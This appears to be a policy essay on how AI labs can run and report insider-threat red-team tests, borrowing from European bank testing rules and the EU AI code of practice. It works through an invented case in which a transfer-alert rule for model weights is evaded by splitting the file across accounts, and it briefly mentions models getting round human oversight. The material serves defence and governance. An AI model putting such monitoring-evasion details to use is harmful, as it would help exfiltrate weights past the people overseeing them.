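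Suppose a lab finds that 30 people could take compressed weights unnoticed, and that 2,000 people can open a folder of research notes that only 12 of them need. The weights should rank first because a stolen copy could do more damage than leaked notes. But restricting the folder to those 12 people takes an afternoon, so the lab should do it the same day. The ranking should decide where scarce engineering time goes, but it shouldn't delay repairs that take little of it.

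Missing logs deserve higher priority than their direct harm suggests, because without those logs the lab cannot tell whether anyone is exploiting its other weaknesses.

Several findings may also share a cause. If five of 12 findings involve accounts with no clear owner, the lab can close those five accounts, but requiring every account to have an owner would also prevent new cases. Under DORA, a bank's summary report must link its findings to their causes and to the order of repairs, which makes such patterns easier to see.

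### When a lab may accept a risk

The ECB lets a bank postpone a repair if the bank can justify the decision, either because the risk is within the bank's own limits or because the repair would cost far more than it is worth. A lab might reasonably leave a weak control on a cluster that it will shut down next month, provided nothing valuable remains there. Saving researchers a few minutes a day is a poor reason to leave weights exposed. Managers at the critical infrastructure organisation had accepted the risk of running the outdated software that helped CISA's team get in.

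A bank's risk limits are a poor guide for an AI lab if they are based mainly on the bank's own losses. If criminals steal a model that can help them make weapons, much of the harm falls on people outside the lab, who had no part in accepting the risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to meet duties under the EU's AI Act, covers risks to society. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, requires companies that sign the code to define in advance which of these risks are acceptable and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that a safeguard fails.

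The code also suggests who should sign off on accepted risks. Executives who run research or products manage the risks from their models. Another executive, who must not run those activities, monitors how they do it, and a board committee or independent body oversees both. A lab could divide responsibility for findings the same way. The head of research could propose accepting a risk, but the monitoring executive would have to agree, and the board committee would see every accepted risk that involved model weights. Someone who is late with a repair should never be able to waive it. If the finding concerns the chief executive's own access, the board should decide.

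A risk acceptance needs an end date as well as a signature. It should also lapse when circumstances change, for example when the lab stores a more capable model on the same system. Without an end date, an exception meant to last a month can become permanent because nobody remembers to review it.

### Why one successful retest is not enough

The European rules do not require the repair plan to include a retest, so a lab should add one. Repeating the original act in that retest shows only that the defences now stop that act.

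In the invented record, the engineers wrote a new rule that adds up each account's transfers over 14 days and raises an alert above 20 gigabytes. When the red team repeated the transfer, the alert came after 56 hours. An analyst stopped the transfer three hours later, when about a third of the file had left. The red team then divided the same file among four accounts, each of which sent less than 16 gigabytes, so the rule raised no alert. The rule solved the problem for a single account, but the lab still needs a limit on the cluster's combined total.

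Someone other than the engineer making the repair should choose the variant and keep it secret until the retest. Otherwise the engineer may unintentionally tailor the repair to the retest. The variant should change one important feature of the original act, such as the number of accounts, the type of file or the destination, so that a failure is easy to interpret.

The retest should also include ordinary work. The lab can run the new rule on a month of real traffic and count how many innocent transfers it flags. A repair that catches the simulated attack may still fail in practice if it adds 60 alerts a day. Later changes can undo a repair that worked, so the lab should repeat simple checks automatically.

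Labs should report repaired findings and retested findings separately. Suppose a lab had 12 findings, repaired nine and successfully retested six of them with a variant of the original test. A claim that it had "closed 75 per cent of its findings" would overstate its progress, because only half had been both repaired and successfully retested.

### Searching for earlier misuse

The test shows that the gap existed but not that the red team was the first to use it. A lab should therefore look for real cases whenever it confirms a serious finding. This search is also an addition to the European repair plan. It could follow these steps:

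1. Preserve the old logs before announcing the finding or changing any systems.
2. Use the history of settings and permissions to work out when the gap opened.
3. Apply the new detection rule to the old logs, leaving out the red team's own activity.
4. Compare every match with approved work.
5. Record which period the search covered and which records were missing.

In the invented case, suppose the old alert threshold had been in place for 14 months and the gateway's logs go back 12. The new rule finds nine earlier transfers in those logs, eight of which match approved projects. The ninth may also be innocent, but somebody has to explain it. If all nine had matched, the lab could report that it found no misuse in the past 12 months, but it could draw no conclusion about the two months before that.

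Only a few people should know about the search, because a real thief might work in the security team or among the engineers fixing the gap. The search should start with a type of activity, such as unusually large total transfers out of the cluster, before it turns to any person. Reviewing everything an unpopular colleague has done would be unfair and would probably miss the person responsible. If the search finds a likely theft, the exercise ends and a normal investigation begins, with the usual legal protections for employees.

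### Who sees the full report

While a bank's test is running, the European Union restricts knowledge of it to the control group, top management, the testers, the company that researches likely threats, and the authority. The defenders receive the red team's report after the attack. The ECB calls the red team's and defenders' reports highly sensitive and says banks must control who can read and copy them, how long they are kept and how they are destroyed. The authority can ask for a version without details such as machine names and network addresses.

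A report on insider weaknesses needs even more care, because every employee who reads it is an insider. A lab could give each owner only the findings they have to fix. The control group, the head of security and the responsible board committee would keep the full report, and the lab would record who opens it. It could also place a canary in the report to reveal an unauthorised copy.

Delaney and colleagues warn that published details of insider defences could guide a dishonest employee. They propose putting these details in a confidential annex for regulators, which would include how many people have each level of access, how the lab monitors them, and its records of security violations. They consider reports about misbehaviour by AI models more suitable for a public summary.

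A public version of a test report can usefully give the dates, the number of scenarios, the access the testers started with, how many acts the defenders blocked, detected and missed, and how many findings are past their deadline. It should leave out exact alert thresholds, the names of systems and any weakness that can still be exploited. Once a repair has passed its retest, the lab can publish more about what went wrong.

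A lab can redact a report to hide a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one, and readers cannot tell which. The caveats about its security controls that Anthropic withheld in August 2026 could be either. An independent reviewer who has read the full report can help by stating whether the public version represents it fairly.

The EU code goes further by having the companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. The report describes the company's security measures and includes any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. Outside reviewers keep control over whether their findings are published, so the company cannot simply rewrite an unwelcome conclusion.

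According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports since April 2026. The trust also approves the reviewers Anthropic chooses. These reviews cover risk reports rather than red-team reports, so they help with insider tests only if the reviewers may see the test results behind the risk reports.

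The authorities that oversee banks' tests can also combine anonymous results to identify common weaknesses across the industry. Anonymity would protect AI labs less well because there are so few of them. The chairs who drafted the EU code's security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its strictest duties. A description of an unusual computing cluster might be enough to identify the company.

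### Fair treatment of staff

Insider tests inevitably record people's mistakes. The report should explain how the process allowed a mistake and name a role only where the fix depends on it. Leaving out a name does not protect someone in a team of three, so the lab may have to combine results from several tests before sharing them. The control group may need to know who was involved to speak to them afterwards, but it can then delete their names.

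It is rarely enough to record the cause as "the analyst ignored the alert". The analyst may have received 200 other alerts that day, or the alert may not have included the name of the system it concerned. The ECB asks banks to consider people, processes and technology when they look for causes, which makes it harder to blame one person and leave everything else unchanged.

A list of employees who have failed tests could also turn into a secret risk score. Managers might use it to decide on promotions, or the security team might start watching those people more closely. Such a score would be unfair and not very informative, because the list would soon include most employees, as the San Diego phishing trial suggests.

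Before testing begins, a lab should promise in writing that results will not enter personnel files, affect pay or promotion, or change how closely it monitors anyone. It should set a date for deleting individual results and let staff representatives check that it has deleted them. The promise needs a narrow exception for real misconduct, and the lab should explain that exception to staff in advance. If a test reveals that someone is selling files, for example, the lab has to investigate, but it should do so separately from the test.

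The European rules require the plan for a test to set ethical limits on deceiving staff, and the ECB adds that the plan should explain how the testers will protect people's privacy. After the test, the testers, defenders and control group give one another feedback. A lab could extend the feedback to any employee the testers deceived, starting with a private explanation of what happened.

Staff also need a safe way to object if managers bury a finding. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy for reporting breaches of its scaling policy and for preventing retaliation. It gives employees more ways to report and lets them ask informally whether something might be a breach. A lab with a similar policy should make clear that ignoring a serious security finding counts as a breach.

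### Testing employees without warning

The case for unannounced tests is that people behave differently when they expect one. Analysts who know that a fake theft will happen on Tuesday will read Tuesday's alerts more carefully, and testers will learn little about how they perform the rest of the year. Under the European rules, banks therefore use a code name for the test and limit who knows about it. If a defender notices the attack, the control group has to look for a way to continue without revealing that it is a test.

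The objections are strongest when the test involves employees outside the security team, such as researchers, who did not agree to be deceived by colleagues when they took the job. If staff come to think that any unusual request could be a test, they may stop helping one another, or stop reporting mistakes because they suspect a trap.

Frequent tests can make a real theft harder to recognise. Suppose a lab simulates four thefts a year and suffers one real theft in ten years. Over that decade, 40 of the 41 apparent thefts would be tests. A defender who assumed that every theft was a test would nearly always be right, but would ignore the real one. Defenders therefore need a rule to treat every case as real until the control group tells them otherwise.

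Some tests target a person's honesty, for example by offering a bribe. The result is hard to interpret because someone who refuses a stranger's offer might accept a friend's a year later, and many who accept might never have received a real offer. The test can also do lasting harm to a person who had done nothing wrong before it. A lab can learn much of what it needs by testing whether employees know how to report an approach and whether someone responds to the report.

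On balance, labs should tell all staff that unannounced tests take place, explain the limits, and keep only the dates and scenarios secret. Surprise is easiest to justify for the security team, whose job is to notice attacks, and for automatic controls, since testing them upsets no one. For everyone else, the lab should use volunteers where it can. Where surprise is essential, it should test a random sample instead of choosing people who seem weak or disloyal. This approach will miss some weaknesses that harsher tests would find, but the lab also needs employees to trust it enough to report their concerns.

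### Who requires or promises insider tests

The EU code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires companies that sign it to set a security goal that covers insider threats and to check their insider defences through "periodic personnel integrity testing". A separate measure calls for frequent red-teaming, as appropriate to the risk, to check network and physical access. The code therefore explicitly calls for testing against insiders but only implies simulated theft. "Integrity testing" could mean anything from checking whether staff follow the rules to offering them a bribe, and the code sets no frequency or pass mark for it.

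A company may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same aim, if it justifies the change to the AI Office. Companies that do not sign must still show that they comply with the AI Act. The security measures do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

Several other measures in the code would be easy to turn into tests, though the code does not include these tests itself. Companies have to keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, so a tester could place a decoy on an unregistered device and see whether anyone finds it. Companies also need alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage. At least every six months, they have to check which people and software have access. They also have to look for signs of tampering in training data.

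It is less clear whether a company has to report a failed test to the AI Office. A company has to update its report if it has good reason to think its argument for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, and it should send the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update. The invented finding might require an update if that argument relied on detecting slow transfers, but it might not if the company relied mainly on other defences.

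California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, impose substantially identical duties on risks from the internal use of AI models, according to Delaney and colleagues. Developers of the most advanced models must publish and follow a plan for managing these risks. The clauses Delaney and colleagues quote cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model getting round human oversight, and whether safeguards are adequate before the company uses a model extensively. Those clauses do not mention simulated insider attacks.

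Delaney and colleagues add that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer that promises insider tests in its plan would therefore have to run them, while one that promises only "appropriate security measures" would have much more freedom. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague. A regulator could counter this by asking for the dates and number of tests in a confidential annex.

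In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to work with outside red teams to simulate sophisticated attacks, including insider threats. It also planned physical red-teaming and regular sweeps for listening devices. But Anthropic called these plans non-binding, and its security standard excludes the insiders with the most access to weights, so the company could meet the standard without passing the hardest of these tests.

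The EU code also calls for companies to describe how far their security follows outside guidance, such as RAND's study of model weights. A company that claims to meet RAND's third security level is also claiming to run insider tests, and the AI Office could reasonably ask to see the results. Banks have much less room for interpretation, because DORA requires at least three attack scenarios and 12 weeks of active testing.
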